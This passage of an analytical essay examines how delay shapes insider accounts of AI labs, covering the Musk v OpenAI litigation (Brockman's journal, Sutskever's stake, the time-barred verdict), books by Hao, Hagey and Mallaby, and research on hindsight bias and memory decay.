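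It's much less clear that the journal proves a plan to deceive. Brockman was comparing several options when he asked, "What will take me to $1B?" His later claim that money came second fits the entry, although the published lines don't rank the two motives. The passage about stealing the nonprofit describes a course of action and condemns it. Musk left the board in 2018, and OpenAI created its for-profit arm the following year, so the entry can be read as a confession in advance or as a scruple that Brockman later overcame or found a way to satisfy, and only Brockman, who is not a neutral witness, could say which.

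Readers have also seen only extracts, chosen mainly by Musk's lawyers. Further extracts could help or hurt Brockman. Authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright asked for the journal in early 2026, and OpenAI objected to a "severe invasion of privacy". Brockman has a fair complaint about privacy. If private notes are shown in court, other executives will presumably stop keeping them, and the next such dispute will depend on memory.

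Brockman's event delay is a little over eight years, from the November 2017 meeting to the unsealing in January 2026. The delay is unusual because he wrote the account at the time and only its publication was late.

### Sutskever's stake and legal fees

Few witnesses keep journals, so most testimony depends on the witness's word. Lawyers therefore ask witnesses what they stand to gain or lose. At his deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever told Molo that he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that it had grown in both amount and value since he left. His lawyer, Agnolucci, told him not to state the value, as she had when Molo asked what his equity was worth in 2023. Molo objected that the figure was relevant to "interest and bias". When asked, Sutskever said he knew of no reason to withhold the details apart from his lawyer's instructions.

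Molo took the matter to the magistrate judge, Thomas Hixson, who rejected the argument that the stake was private. The Logic's *Court in Musk suit orders Sutskever to disclose OpenAI stake* reports the reasoning of Musk's lawyers, which was that the money might colour the testimony and so they deserved to know how much there was. Hixson ordered a second deposition. He also ordered Sutskever to hand over the "Brockman memo", a document critical of Brockman that Sutskever had sent to the board in 2023. (MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) attributes the memo to Brockman, but Sutskever testified that he had drafted it.)

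Sutskever did not comply at once. He tried to limit what he would say and put conditions on handing over the memo, and Musk asked the court to start contempt proceedings. According to CTech, Hixson declined on 29 October because his order had set no firm deadline, and then set one for 5 November. Gonzalez Rogers told Sutskever to "exercise more restraint" after he filed motions against the order while federal court staff were working unpaid.

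The public learned the figure on 11 May 2026, when Sutskever testified at trial. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he valued the stake at about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion by the trial. A rise in the share price could explain nearly all of the difference, because investors had raised OpenAI's valuation from $500 billion to $730 billion, excluding new investment.

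Musk wanted the defendants to give up as much as $134 billion. Sutskever's $7 billion stake was roughly 0.8% of a company worth $852 billion. If OpenAI had paid the whole sum and its value had fallen by the same amount, he would have lost about $1.1 billion. This estimate is crude, since Microsoft was also a defendant and the money was to go to OpenAI's own nonprofit, but it shows the rough size of his financial interest in the case.

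This interest gives him a reason to favour OpenAI, so his testimony is more believable when it hurts the company and less so when it helps. He confirmed under oath that he had accused Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of lying, which could only hurt a company in which he held billions. His stake can't explain that, though an old quarrel with Altman might. At trial he also said that becoming a for-profit had been the consensus way forward, because "if there's no funding, there is no big computer". That helped OpenAI on the point in dispute, so a careful reader would want a supporting document from the time before relying on it.

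askhoma.pages.dev's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, a copy of a WIRED report, says that Musk's lawyers asked to treat Sutskever as a hostile witness because of his stake, but the judge refused. Hostile status would have let them ask him leading questions, which lawyers normally can't ask a witness they have called themselves.

The legal fees are harder to interpret. Sutskever said at his deposition that he wasn't sure who was paying his lawyers. He had received no bills and thought OpenAI was "probably" paying, because he didn't know who else it would be. Companies often cover the legal costs of former directors and officers for things they did in the job, so this may be ordinary. Even so, a party to the case was probably paying the lawyer who decided which questions he should refuse to answer. But that lawyer, Agnolucci, fought OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, nearly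 as hard as she fought Musk's. She called Eddy's questions a waste of time and once threatened to end the session.

### How litigation keeps people quiet

A lawsuit can also delay accounts that people might otherwise have given. The other side can quote a witness's interviews in court, so lawyers usually advise clients to say nothing while a case is pending. Sutskever testified that he had discussed the deposition only with his lawyers. He had also not spoken to the reporter who wrote the Wall Street Journal's account of Altman's removal. Outsiders can't tell how much of that silence was due to legal advice and how much to temperament. But Musk's two complaints kept the matter in court from February 2024, except for a gap of about two months, and Sutskever did not leave OpenAI until that May.

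The parties to a lawsuit are more willing than witnesses to make material public. OpenAI published some of Musk's old emails in March 2024, within days of the first complaint. Companies release what helps them, and the witnesses who could add the rest have been told to wait before speaking.

If a case settles before trial, insiders may never testify. Musk texted Brockman on 25 April 2026, two days before the trial opened, to gauge his interest in a settlement. Brockman suggested that both sides drop their claims. Musk allegedly replied that Brockman and Altman would be "the most hated men in America" by the end of the week. OpenAI wanted the jury to hear about this exchange, but Gonzalez Rogers refused because its lawyers should have raised it while Musk was on the stand. If Musk had accepted, Sutskever would have had no reason to state the size of the stake in open court, and Toner and McCauley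 would not have testified to a jury. The journal would still have been public, because the judge had needed it in January.

In another of Musk's lawsuits, against Apple and OpenAI, Apple settled. The judge refused OpenAI's request to see the terms, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026). Outsiders have little chance of reading such an agreement if even a remaining defendant can't.

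Whether a case settles depends largely on what the plaintiff wants, and Musk wanted more than the truth about 2017. He owned a competitor, xAI, and in 2025 had led an investor group's bid for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the lawsuit the work of a competitor who had not got his way. He may well be right, which is a reason to distrust Musk's summary of the evidence, but it doesn't affect what Brockman wrote in a journal years before anyone sued. Obtaining that journal took two years of legal work that few people other than a very rich competitor would have paid for.

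### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to unanimously reject Musk's claims because he had sued too late. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have decided otherwise. She accepted the jury's finding at once and dismissed the claims.

A statute of limitations sets how long someone has to sue. The period may start when the wrong happens, or later, when the injured person learns of it or should have learned of it. Musk filed on 5 August 2024, so under a three-year limit his claim was on time only if he learned of the alleged breach after early August 2021. For Microsoft, which he added in November 2024, the cutoff was November 2021. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reported before the verdict that the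 jury's form put the time-limit questions first and that they could end its work early. They did, and the jurors never reached the questions about whether Altman and Brockman had broken a promise or enriched themselves unjustly.

Neither side can therefore claim that the verdict settled what happened in 2017. Musk complained of a "calendar technicality", and he was right on that narrow point. The finding does bear on one piece of testimony, Musk's own account of slowly realising, in three phases, what OpenAI was becoming. He said the last phase began around 2022, which was safely within the time limit. The Ringer (2026) found this timing convenient, given tweets, emails and term sheets in which he seemed to have reached the same view years earlier. The jury evidently gave those older documents more weight than his testimony.

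Musk had a legal reason to remember learning late, and OpenAI had one to show that he had known early. Historians reading the transcript should discount both sides' claims about who knew what and when, because the case depended on that question. Forgetting can also help a witness. The Ringer also quotes observers who tried to count the answers of "I don't recall" or "I don't remember" and got between 150 and 200, nearly all from Musk's side of the case.

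An insider who waits for a safer moment to speak may do so after the time limit for a lawsuit has passed. Suppose a lab misled a donor in 2018 and an insider first describes it in 2026. If the donor had no reason to suspect anything until then, the time limit may start in 2026 and the donor can still sue. But if the donor complained in emails in 2019, a three-year limit ran out in 2022, however good the insider's evidence is. Brockman's journal fits the second case. The public learned a great deal from it, but Musk had suspected what it showed long before he read it.

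Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (The Decoder, 2026) describes only this announcement, although its headline implies that he had already appealed. The verdict covered three claims, and an appeal normally has to wait until the judge has dealt with all of them. Molo said he expected to ask the judge for permission to appeal sooner.

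Musk's appeal looks unlikely to succeed. Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said that such findings are very rarely open to appeal because the rule is usually clear. Musk's best ground for appeal may be the unusual advisory jury, which he called a "fig leaf" for the judge. But advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court, Shari Diamond of Northwestern University said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), so the appeal judges would review Gonzalez Rogers's decision, not the jurors'.

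If Musk won a new trial, Brockman and Sutskever could be testifying again about the events of 2017 a decade later. They may have to anyway, since Musk's other claims and OpenAI's counterclaims still have no trial date.

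## Books and long investigations

Two long books about OpenAI went on sale on 20 May 2025, four months before Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* draws on interviews with about 90 current and former OpenAI staff. Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* is a biography of Altman, who spent hours talking to Hagey for it.

The publication date has little to do with when the sources chose to talk. American publishers usually release books on Tuesdays, and neither publisher would have wanted to publish second on the same subject. Readers need the interview date to judge how fresh a source's memory was, but books usually omit it for unnamed sources.

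### From interview to publication

The event delay of an account in a book is the time from the event to the interview plus the time from the interview to publication. Suppose an engineer tells a reporter in January 2024 about a meeting in March 2023, and the book comes out in May 2025. The engineer's memory of the meeting was ten months old at the interview, but the public waited 26 months for information that someone could have acted on.

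The reporter and the source first agree on terms. The reporter can usually publish information given "on background" without naming the source. Information given "off the record" can't be published, but it may help the reporter find someone else who will confirm it. Hao told GIJN's *‘Every Reporter has an AI Story to Tell’* (2025) that she keeps a spreadsheet for every investigation, listing each source, the status of the interview and sometimes the agreed terms.

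Book publishers generally leave fact-checking to authors, who hire checkers at their own expense, and the quality varies a great deal. Steven Rosenbaum used AI chatbots as research tools for *The Future of Truth* and sent what they produced to a fact-checker. A week after the book came out in May 2026, he admitted that it contained false or misattributed quotations that the chatbots had invented.

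Reporters also write to the people and companies they are about to criticise, so they can respond before publication. Hao calls this a "no surprises" email, and told GIJN that she regretted not doing it properly early in her career. A lawyer reads the manuscript for libel, paying particular attention to passages where an unnamed source accuses a named person. Publishers usually want the finished text several months before the release date, though they can hurry a topical book.

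Excerpts can make an account public before the book comes out. The Wall Street Journal ran Hagey's account of Altman's removal on 28 March 2025, more than seven weeks before her book was published. Hao's excerpts in The Atlantic, MIT Technology Review and Business Insider all appeared within days of her book's publication, when they would help sales most.

A reporter who also writes for a newspaper or magazine can publish some findings before the book comes out. Hao and Charlie Warzel published a story in The Atlantic two days after Altman's removal, based on conversations with ten current and former OpenAI employees. Bob Woodward drew heavy criticism in 2020 for waiting. President Trump had told him on tape in February that the coronavirus was deadlier than flu, but the public didn't hear it until September, shortly before Woodward's book *Rage* came out. Woodward replied that he had needed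 time to find out whether what Trump told him was true. That is a reasonable defence for a history, but an insider who wants to warn people about a model about to launch should probably not give the story to someone writing a book.

What insiders tell an author can go unpublished for years. Hao first spent three days inside OpenAI in August 2019, according to PBS's *New book Empire of AI investigates OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT*. Anything she heard then and kept for the book waited five years and nine months. Hagey's book grew out of a profile of Altman that she and Berber Jin published in spring 2023, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Sam Altman Has Some Unfinished Business*. Most of her interviews therefore probably waited less than two years.

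### Hao without access, Hagey with it

Hao told Democracy Now! in *Journalist Karen Hao on Sam Altman, OpenAI & the “Quasi-Religious” Push* that OpenAI disliked the profile she wrote after her 2019 visit and refused to talk to her for three years. Deck (2025) reports in *The True Threat of OpenAI* that the company's communications team later invited her to interview staff at its headquarters for her book, then withdrew the invitation. NPR noted in *Journalist Karen Hao discusses her book Empire of AI* (2025) that Altman did not give her an interview either.

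Hao told Hendrix (2025), in *Decolonizing the Future*, that she had planned a book about the AI industry as a new form of empire, and added the reporting from inside OpenAI because the story needed a backbone. In a statement quoted by C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence*, she counts over 300 interviews with around 260 people, as well as "an extensive trove of correspondence and documents". According to Hendrix, 90 of these people were current or former OpenAI staff, and another 40 came from Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Scale AI. About half of her sources were therefore outside these companies, including data workers in Kenya and water activists in Chile. The work drew on seven years of reporting for three publications.

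In her author's note, Hao says she put emails and Slack messages in quotation marks only if she had a copy or a screenshot or they appeared in a lawsuit, with one exception that she marks. She says she reconstructed dialogue from people's memories, notes made at the time or, where the endnotes mention it, recordings. For most remembered quotations, she or her fact-checkers asked the person for the words again several months later. Each scene needed at least two people, or documents, to support it.

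Asking someone the same question twice is a good way to catch improvised answers, but it is less useful for catching sincere mistakes, because people can repeat the same wrong version for years.

W. W. Norton gives the number of interviews Hagey conducted for *The Optimist* as "more than two hundred", while the description at Linden Tree Books gives more than 250. Both can be true, but neither shows how many of the interviewees had worked at OpenAI. They include Altman's family, friends, teachers, mentors and investors, so a large part of the book concerns events before OpenAI existed.

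Altman's cooperation gave Hagey material that Hao could not get, such as his own memories of his childhood. But it may also have weakened the book. Transformer's *Book Review* found Hagey "sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word", especially on OpenAI's exit agreements. A subject who spends hours with a biographer can answer each accusation in the text, and his accusers usually can't respond to his answers.

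In *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*, Cadwalladr (2026) suggested to Hao that losing access had probably helped her. Hao replied that being cut off had alarmed her at first, but her mentors had advised her to look for another way in rather than play "the access game". She also thinks many reporters still trade favourable coverage for information. Penguin Random House's publicity nevertheless calls her a "longtime AI insider with intimate access" to Altman's world, although she had never worked at an AI lab and Altman would not speak to her.

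### Two books, partly the same witnesses

Altman helped one of the two reporters and opposed the other, but their portraits of him are similar. Transformer found that Hao corroborated virtually everything in Hagey's book, and that both describe a leader with a habit of dishonesty. This agreement suggests that access did not determine the reporters' conclusions.

Agreement between the two books is less reassuring about the events than about the reporting, because Hao and Hagey seem to have relied largely on the same people. If a former executive described the same meeting to both of them, the second book confirms that the first reporter took accurate notes, but not that the executive remembered the meeting correctly. Someone who spoke to both reporters is still only one witness, and readers can't count the witnesses when they are unnamed.

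Scenes that many people saw are easier to check. Hao twice describes company retreats at which Sutskever burned a wooden effigy that stood for a deceitful superintelligence. Many employees presumably watched, so a reporter could ask several of them separately. Hagey writes that Sutskever was "terrified" that Altman would find out about his talks with the board. Sutskever later testified that he had not spoken to the reporter behind the Wall Street Journal's account of Altman's removal, which was an excerpt from Hagey's book, so her description of his fear must have come from someone else or from a document. It may be right, and other parts of his testimony are relevant to it, but it is another person's report of what he felt.

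### The pull of a single story

A book of 400 or 500 pages needs a unifying theme, and the author chooses it knowing how things turned out. Hagey's theme is the consistency of Altman's character. At Loopt, the location-sharing company Altman ran in his twenties, senior managers complained to the board that he sometimes said things that weren't true, and a dozen of them later called for his replacement. These events closely resemble those at OpenAI, but Hagey was asking about Loopt when everyone knew that OpenAI's board had removed Altman over candour, and hindsight bias could make an old quarrel seem more ominous than it had at the time. A letter to Loopt's board from those years would be much stronger evidence than a colleague's recollection in 2024.

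The same caution applies to flattering details. At the start of college, Altman supposedly listed what he wanted to work on, with AI first. A dated copy would settle the matter. Without one, a person who runs an AI company could easily misremember such a detail.

Hao's main theme is empire, and hindsight explains less of it. She published a series on "AI colonialism" for MIT Technology Review before ChatGPT came out, so she is unlikely to have invented the theme to fit OpenAI's success, but she also had a thesis before she did most of the interviews. Transformer called her reporting "exemplary" but complained that polemics often undermined it, with scattered and one-sided arguments about economics and the dangers of future AI. Deck liked the argument but thought it often slipped into the background when Hao returned to corporate intrigue.

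Hao has answered a related criticism, that books like hers make too much of Altman's personality. When Cadwalladr asked whether a more upright chief executive would be better, Hao said character matters because these people hold so much power. She also wanted to show how often petty rivalries drive their decisions. But she thought replacing a bad person with a good one wouldn't fix the real problem, which is that a few people make decisions for billions who can't hold them to account.

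This reply is useful to anyone who reads the book as evidence. Hao's conclusion about power doesn't depend on whether Altman lied in a particular meeting, so readers can judge her empire argument separately from the accuracy of the scenes she describes.

### Mallaby on DeepMind

Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, published in March 2026, is the year's main book based on accounts from a lab's own people. Penguin says Mallaby had three years of "unprecedented access" to DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis, and conducted hundreds of hours of interviews, including with detractors and rivals. More than thirty of those hours were with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*.

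The book mainly adds Hassabis's own account, at greater length than a resignation letter or deposition allows. Digitopoly's *Book review* (2026), which gets the title slightly wrong, praises its "intimate, immediate portrayal" and its insight into how Hassabis works and deals with others in the field. Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*, finds the book engaging and highlights its large questions, such as whether a machine could ever reproduce love or intuition.

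Hassabis still runs the company, so he has no exit delay, but his event delays are very long. DeepMind was founded in 2010, so a story about its founding was already about thirteen years old when Mallaby's access began, and could have taken up to three more years to reach readers. Hassabis also had a strong incentive to present the company well. The detractors in the book help offset that bias, provided they were in a position to know what happened.

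### Why lab staff have written so few memoirs

Hao, Hagey and Mallaby are journalists or professional authors. First-person books by people who worked at the labs are rare, and the few that exist tend to be about subjects other than the labs. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, published *The Coming Wave* with Michael Bhaskar in 2023, but it is mainly an argument about how to contain powerful technologies.

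Contracts explain part of this. OpenAI's old exit papers contained a lifelong promise of silence, which Piper described in a passage quoted by Willison. That promise would have ruled out a critical memoir. OpenAI has released most people from it, but the confidentiality clauses remain, and a memoir without private information about the company would have very little in it. Authors also normally promise in their publishing contracts that the book breaks no such agreement, so they may have to pay if the lab sues.

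A book also pays poorly by the standards of these companies. A $500,000 advance would be generous for a former researcher's first book, and an agent's usual 15% would reduce it to $425,000. The sellers below the cap in OpenAI's October 2025 share sale averaged a little over $8 million each, about nineteen times as much. Many people who leave also go straight to another lab or start a company, and a tell-all book would make a bad first impression on their future colleagues.

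Someone who mainly wants to get information out has easier options than writing a book. A blog post took Calvin French-Owen about three weeks. Talking to Hao on background took an afternoon or so, and the book was published under her name.

It may be too early for memoirs. Hagey, a professional reporter, took about two years to go from a newspaper profile to a finished book. A safety researcher who left OpenAI in late 2024 and started writing at once would be finishing about now. The lack of memoirs in December 2026 is therefore weak evidence that nobody is writing one.

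### *Careless People*

Sarah Wynn-Williams's Facebook memoir, *Careless People*, suggests how an insider's book might reach the public. She worked at the company from 2011 until it dismissed her in 2017, and the book was published on 11 March 2025, more than seven years later. She had taken her allegations to the SEC in April 2024, eleven months before the book came out.

Meta called the book a mix of out-of-date, previously reported claims and false accusations against its executives. It went to arbitration at once and, the day after publication, won the order barring Wynn-Williams from promoting the book. The arbitrator also told her to stop further distribution as far as she could. The order did not bind the publisher, which kept selling the book, and in issuing it the arbitrator did not rule on whether her claims were true. *Careless People* became a bestseller, probably helped by the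 publicity. In April 2025 Wynn-Williams testified to a US Senate subcommittee.

For lab employees, the lesson is mixed. Meta failed to stop the book, but the legal risk fell on the author, not the publisher. The order also made it hard for Wynn-Williams to answer critics in public, supply documents and concede mistakes, as any author of a disputed memoir should. Readers therefore lost some of the argument that would have helped them judge whether she or Meta is right about a given scene.

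Wynn-Williams may have kept notes or emails, so the gap of more than seven years doesn't mean that she relied on memories that old. Delay affects a memoir author's recall only until the author writes things down, and that date is usually private.

### A thousandfold error and how Hao corrected it

Hao was free to answer her critics. The best-documented dispute about her book is over a data centre's water use. In *Empire of AI* she wrote that a data centre Google proposed in Cerrillos, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's roughly 88,000 residents. Three days after publication, she made the same claim to Hendrix.

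Nobody seems to have challenged Hao's figure in public until November 2025, when the blogger Andy Masley checked it in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading* (Masley, 2025). He used the two numbers she had divided, which she gave in an endnote. By those numbers, each resident used about 0.2 litres of water a day, less than a person needs to drink. Masley suspected that Hao had mistaken cubic metres for litres. When she sent him the document behind her figure, he replied that it confirmed his criticism.

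On 17 December, Hao (2025) published a correction and took "full responsibility". The Chilean government document had used the wrong unit, so the population's consumption was a thousand times higher than it appeared. Her corrected sum is

5,329,584,000 litres ÷ 5,097,946,720 litres ≈ 1.045

in place of 1,045. She also changed a sentence on AI's global water use, because she had written that AI could "consume" an amount of water that the underlying study expected it to withdraw. Most of that water goes back to its source.

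Hao rejected some of the criticisms. Masley argued that her figure for the data centre was the most water Google was allowed to draw, and that a Google site in Oregon with a similar permit had used only about a fifth of its allowance. Hao replied that there was no agreed discount for an unbuilt data centre, and that companies sometimes ask for more water later. Masley still disagreed with parts of her presentation, but praised her for engaging and for fixing both main errors.

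The correction came almost seven months after publication, but only about a month after Masley's post. A newspaper could have changed its website the same afternoon, but Hao had to send new wording to her publisher. A paperback followed on 14 April 2026, according to Penguin. Hardbacks already sold will still have the old number. Bateman and Masley (2026) were still discussing in July how a bestselling book had overstated AI's water use a thousandfold.

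Masley could find this mistake because Hao had printed her figures and their source. Readers can check much less in the chapters about life inside OpenAI. If an unnamed executive gave Hao the wrong month for a meeting, or attributed a remark to the wrong person, only someone who was in the room could notice, and that person might be bound by a confidentiality clause or prefer not to reveal having been there. Hao's second source for each scene gives some protection. But she and her fact-checkers missed the error in the water figure even though they had a government document for it, and the figure was in a bestseller for six months before anyone checked it against the number of residents.

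## What years of delay do to memory

Hao could correct her water figure because she had the document behind it. A source who misremembers a meeting often has nothing comparable to check, and may sound just as sure as one who remembers it well. Psychologists measure such errors by recording what people think at the time and asking them again months or years later. Their results suggest people lose a lot of detail in the first year and much less after that. People who know how things turned out also tend to overstate how much they foresaw, though usually only modestly.

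### Knowing the ending

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it seemed before it was known. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments on students in Israel.

In the first, students read about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group then gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. Four other groups read the same text with an extra sentence saying that one of the four had happened, which was false for three of the groups. Fischhoff ran six versions with 80 to 100 students each. In all 24 comparisons, students who were told an outcome had happened rated it as more likely than students who were told no outcome. The average rise was 10.8 percentage points. The largest was for a British victory,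 which students rated at 34% without the ending and 57% with it.

The ending also changed which facts students considered important. One sentence in the passage said that British officers had learned caution only after heavy setbacks. Students who thought the British had won gave that sentence much more weight than those who thought the Gurkhas had won. An insider who knows that a board removed its chief executive may likewise recall the odd remarks that pointed towards a crisis more easily than the uneventful weeks between them.

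In the second experiment, 80 students learned the ending but had to answer as if they hadn't. Their estimates still rose by an average of 9.2 points, so trying to ignore the outcome barely helped. In the third, 94 students had to guess how other students who didn't know the ending had answered. Those who knew the ending guessed 8.7 points too high on average.

The third result is a reason to be cautious about accusations. A former employee who says in 2026 that executives must have known in 2023 where a decision would lead may be crediting them with knowledge that nobody had at the time. *Looking Backward and Forward* (Bernstein, 2016) gives an example. In 2012 an Italian court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed about 300 people. Bernstein thinks the court probably overestimated what they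 could have known. An appeal court later acquitted the scientists.

### Recalled predictions and the shift index

Insiders often describe what they believed at the time. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested this kind of memory around President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before the trips, students at two Israeli universities gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of a visit, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Two weeks to about eight months later, the researchers asked them without warning to write down the probabilities they had given, and 116 did.

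For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% mostly remembered giving lower ones, close to the 50% expected by chance. The students also forgot how often the news had surprised them. They believed that one in ten of the events they had originally rated at 0% had occurred, but according to the probabilities they later remembered giving, hardly any event they had considered unlikely had occurred.

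A simple index measures how far a remembered estimate has moved towards the outcome:

shift index = (recalled estimate − original estimate) ÷ (outcome − original estimate)

The outcome is 100% if the event happened and 0% if it didn't. An index of 0 means accurate recall, and an index of 1 means the person now remembers having been certain of the actual outcome. Suppose an engineer gave a new model a 30% chance of causing a serious incident, the incident happened, and the engineer now recalls saying 50%. The index is (50 − 30) ÷ (100 − 30) = 20 ÷ 70, or about 0.29.

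Fischhoff and Beyth used the same two percentages to explain why the mistake matters. Someone who remembers 50% may decide to prepare for any future risk that seems 50% likely, and so be unprepared again when the next 30% risk comes true.

Their students' errors could be larger than this. On the line the researchers fitted to typical answers, a student who had given an event a 30% chance would recall about 65% after it happened, which gives an index of 0.5. Ordinary forgetting probably explains part of that rise, because people who can't remember a low number may guess something nearer the middle. Some points on the line also come from five or fewer answers. If the event did not happen, the student would recall about 26%, which gives an index of 0.14.

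The index can make small errors look large. Someone who said 90% and recalls 95% also scores 0.5 for a five-point error, so it helps to give the original figures too. The index also requires an estimate recorded before the outcome. Making a forecast didn't seem to protect the students' memories, since others who hadn't made one and had to reconstruct what they would have said showed much the same bias. A safety researcher who wrote down a forecast in 2023 would have to look it up in 2026 to benefit from it.

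Fischhoff and Beyth's study does not settle whether a longer delay makes the bias worse. For events that had happened, 67% of students showed the bias after about two weeks and 84% after three months or more, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. For events that had not happened, the share fell from 64% to 51%. The longest gap was well under a year, so the study provides little evidence about accounts that come two or eight years late.

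### "I said it", "it had to happen", "I knew it"

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) divides the bias into three parts. Memory distortion is misremembering one's earlier judgement. Inevitability is the belief that the outcome had to happen. Foreseeability is the belief that one saw it coming.

The engineer who said 30% and recalls 50% has a distorted memory. A colleague who correctly recalls saying 30% might now believe that an incident was certain with those managers in charge, which is inevitability. A third might claim to have known all along, which is foreseeability. Roese and Vohs describe the evidence for this division as sparse and think the three are only partly separate, because people who believe they foresaw something usually also believe it was bound to happen. The division is still useful because a reader can check a misremembered estimate against an old email but can't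 check a belief about what was inevitable.

The three parts also seem to have different causes. Memory distortion comes mainly from people fitting new information into what they already know. The sense of inevitability comes from explaining events, and Roese and Vohs report that a better story produces a stronger bias. That is a concern for the books about OpenAI, which needed a unifying theme, and for any insider who has told the same story many times. Foreseeability depends more on motive, since people like to think well of themselves and avoid blame. Someone whose reputation depends on having warned early has a strong reason to remember the warning as clearer than it was.

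Kokotajlo recalls considering leaving OpenAI before the board crisis. His resignation a few months after the crisis is consistent with that memory, but by the time he spoke, events had made early doubts seem justified, so his recollection alone can't show how strong his doubts had been.

Hindsight bias does not explain every self-serving memory. It should make people remember suspecting trouble early, but Musk remembered recognising it late, which suited his legal case.

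Learning from events is also different from hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs point out that knowing an outcome helps with decisions about the future. A former employee who concludes after leaving that a launch was reckless may well be right. The only error would be claiming that this was already obvious at the time.

### How big the bias is

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 results from 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate of its likelihood than about 65% of people who don't. With no bias, the figure would be 50%. Studies of real events and case histories found smaller effects than studies that used almanac questions, such as the distance between two cities. Insider accounts concern real events,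 so the smaller effects are more relevant to them.

*The hindsight bias*, an earlier review of 122 studies (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), called the overall effect small, with a correlation of 0.17. This converts to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the review nearly agrees with Guilbault and colleagues' result, even though 0.17 looks much weaker.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of attempts to replicate Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, lists two failures and one success. One of the failures is a 2025 study by Seda and colleagues, who registered their plan in advance and concluded that Fischhoff's experiment had "low replicability". The success is a 2021 study of 890 participants by Chen and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the ending.

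The failures make the original numbers less trustworthy, but an effect that appears across so many studies is probably real. It may still be smaller than the reviews suggest, because studies that find nothing are harder to publish, and only 12 of the 95 that Guilbault and colleagues combined were unpublished. Hindsight bias is therefore a reason to discount somewhat the foresight that an insider claims, but not to dismiss a late account altogether.

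Fessel, Epstude and Roese (2009) also found in *Hindsight bias redefined* that people were well aware afterwards that they had been uncertain, and that they judged the past with considerable accuracy in other ways. An insider who says "I was worried but not sure" is probably easier to believe than one who says "I knew".

Researchers disagree about whether interviewers can reduce the bias. Guilbault and colleagues found that it was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Eight years later, Roese and Vohs were more hopeful about asking people to consider other explanations for what happened. A reporter loses little by asking a source how a meeting might have ended differently, but shouldn't assume that the question has removed the bias.

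### Forgetting after 11 September 2001

The best long-term evidence on forgetting and confidence comes from a survey that began within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Long-term memory for the terrorist attack of September 11* (2009), Hirst, Phelps and colleagues asked people in seven American cities how they had heard the news, where they were at the time, what they were doing and how they felt. They repeated the questions 11 and 35 months after the attacks, and 391 people answered all three surveys.

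After 11 months, people gave the same answers as in the first week only 63% of the time, and after 35 months, 57% of the time. Most of the loss came in the first year, but people hardly noticed it. They rated their confidence at 4.41 out of 5 after 11 months and 4.25 after 35, a difference that was not statistically significant.

*A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015) covers 202 people who answered every survey. Their answers were no less consistent with the first survey after ten years than after three, at around 60%, and their confidence was still high. But by then, a person's confidence had almost no correlation (0.07) with how consistent their answers were.

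People often repeated their mistakes. In the first week, one participant wrote that they had been in the kitchen making breakfast. A year later the same person remembered folding laundry in a dorm room, and in the third and tenth years remembered ironing there. About 43% of the inconsistent answers in the ten-year survey repeated an inconsistent answer from the three-year survey. Two late interviews that agree, like those Hao used to check quotations, may therefore contain the same mistake.

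Memory for feelings was worse than memory for the other circumstances. People described their first emotional reaction consistently only 42% of the time after 11 months and 37% after 35 months. An insider's account of feeling frightened or trusting three years ago therefore deserves more doubt than a statement about who was in the room. Memory for motives is probably weak in the same way, though the survey did not cover it.

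These results suggest that the time since an event affects the accuracy of an account more than the time since its author left the company. A post written on the day its author resigns, about a meeting two years earlier, relies on a memory as old as the one behind a deposition given two years after a meeting. Because forgetting slows over time, an account may lose less accuracy between the third year and the tenth than between the first week and the end of the first year.

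Not every study has found that forgetting levels off. Schmolck, Buffalo and Squire studied how people remembered hearing the verdict in the O.J. Simpson trial. About 10% of those memories had major distortions after 15 months, and more than 40% did after 32 months. Hirst and colleagues suggested in 2009 that this result might be an anomaly. Their ten-year data support that view, though one long study of one event can't settle the question.

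The study has limits too. It measured consistency, and a person's first answer could have been wrong. Only about one in ten of the people who answered the first survey completed all four. The participants were also remembering how they had heard some news, which is different from remembering a decision they took part in.

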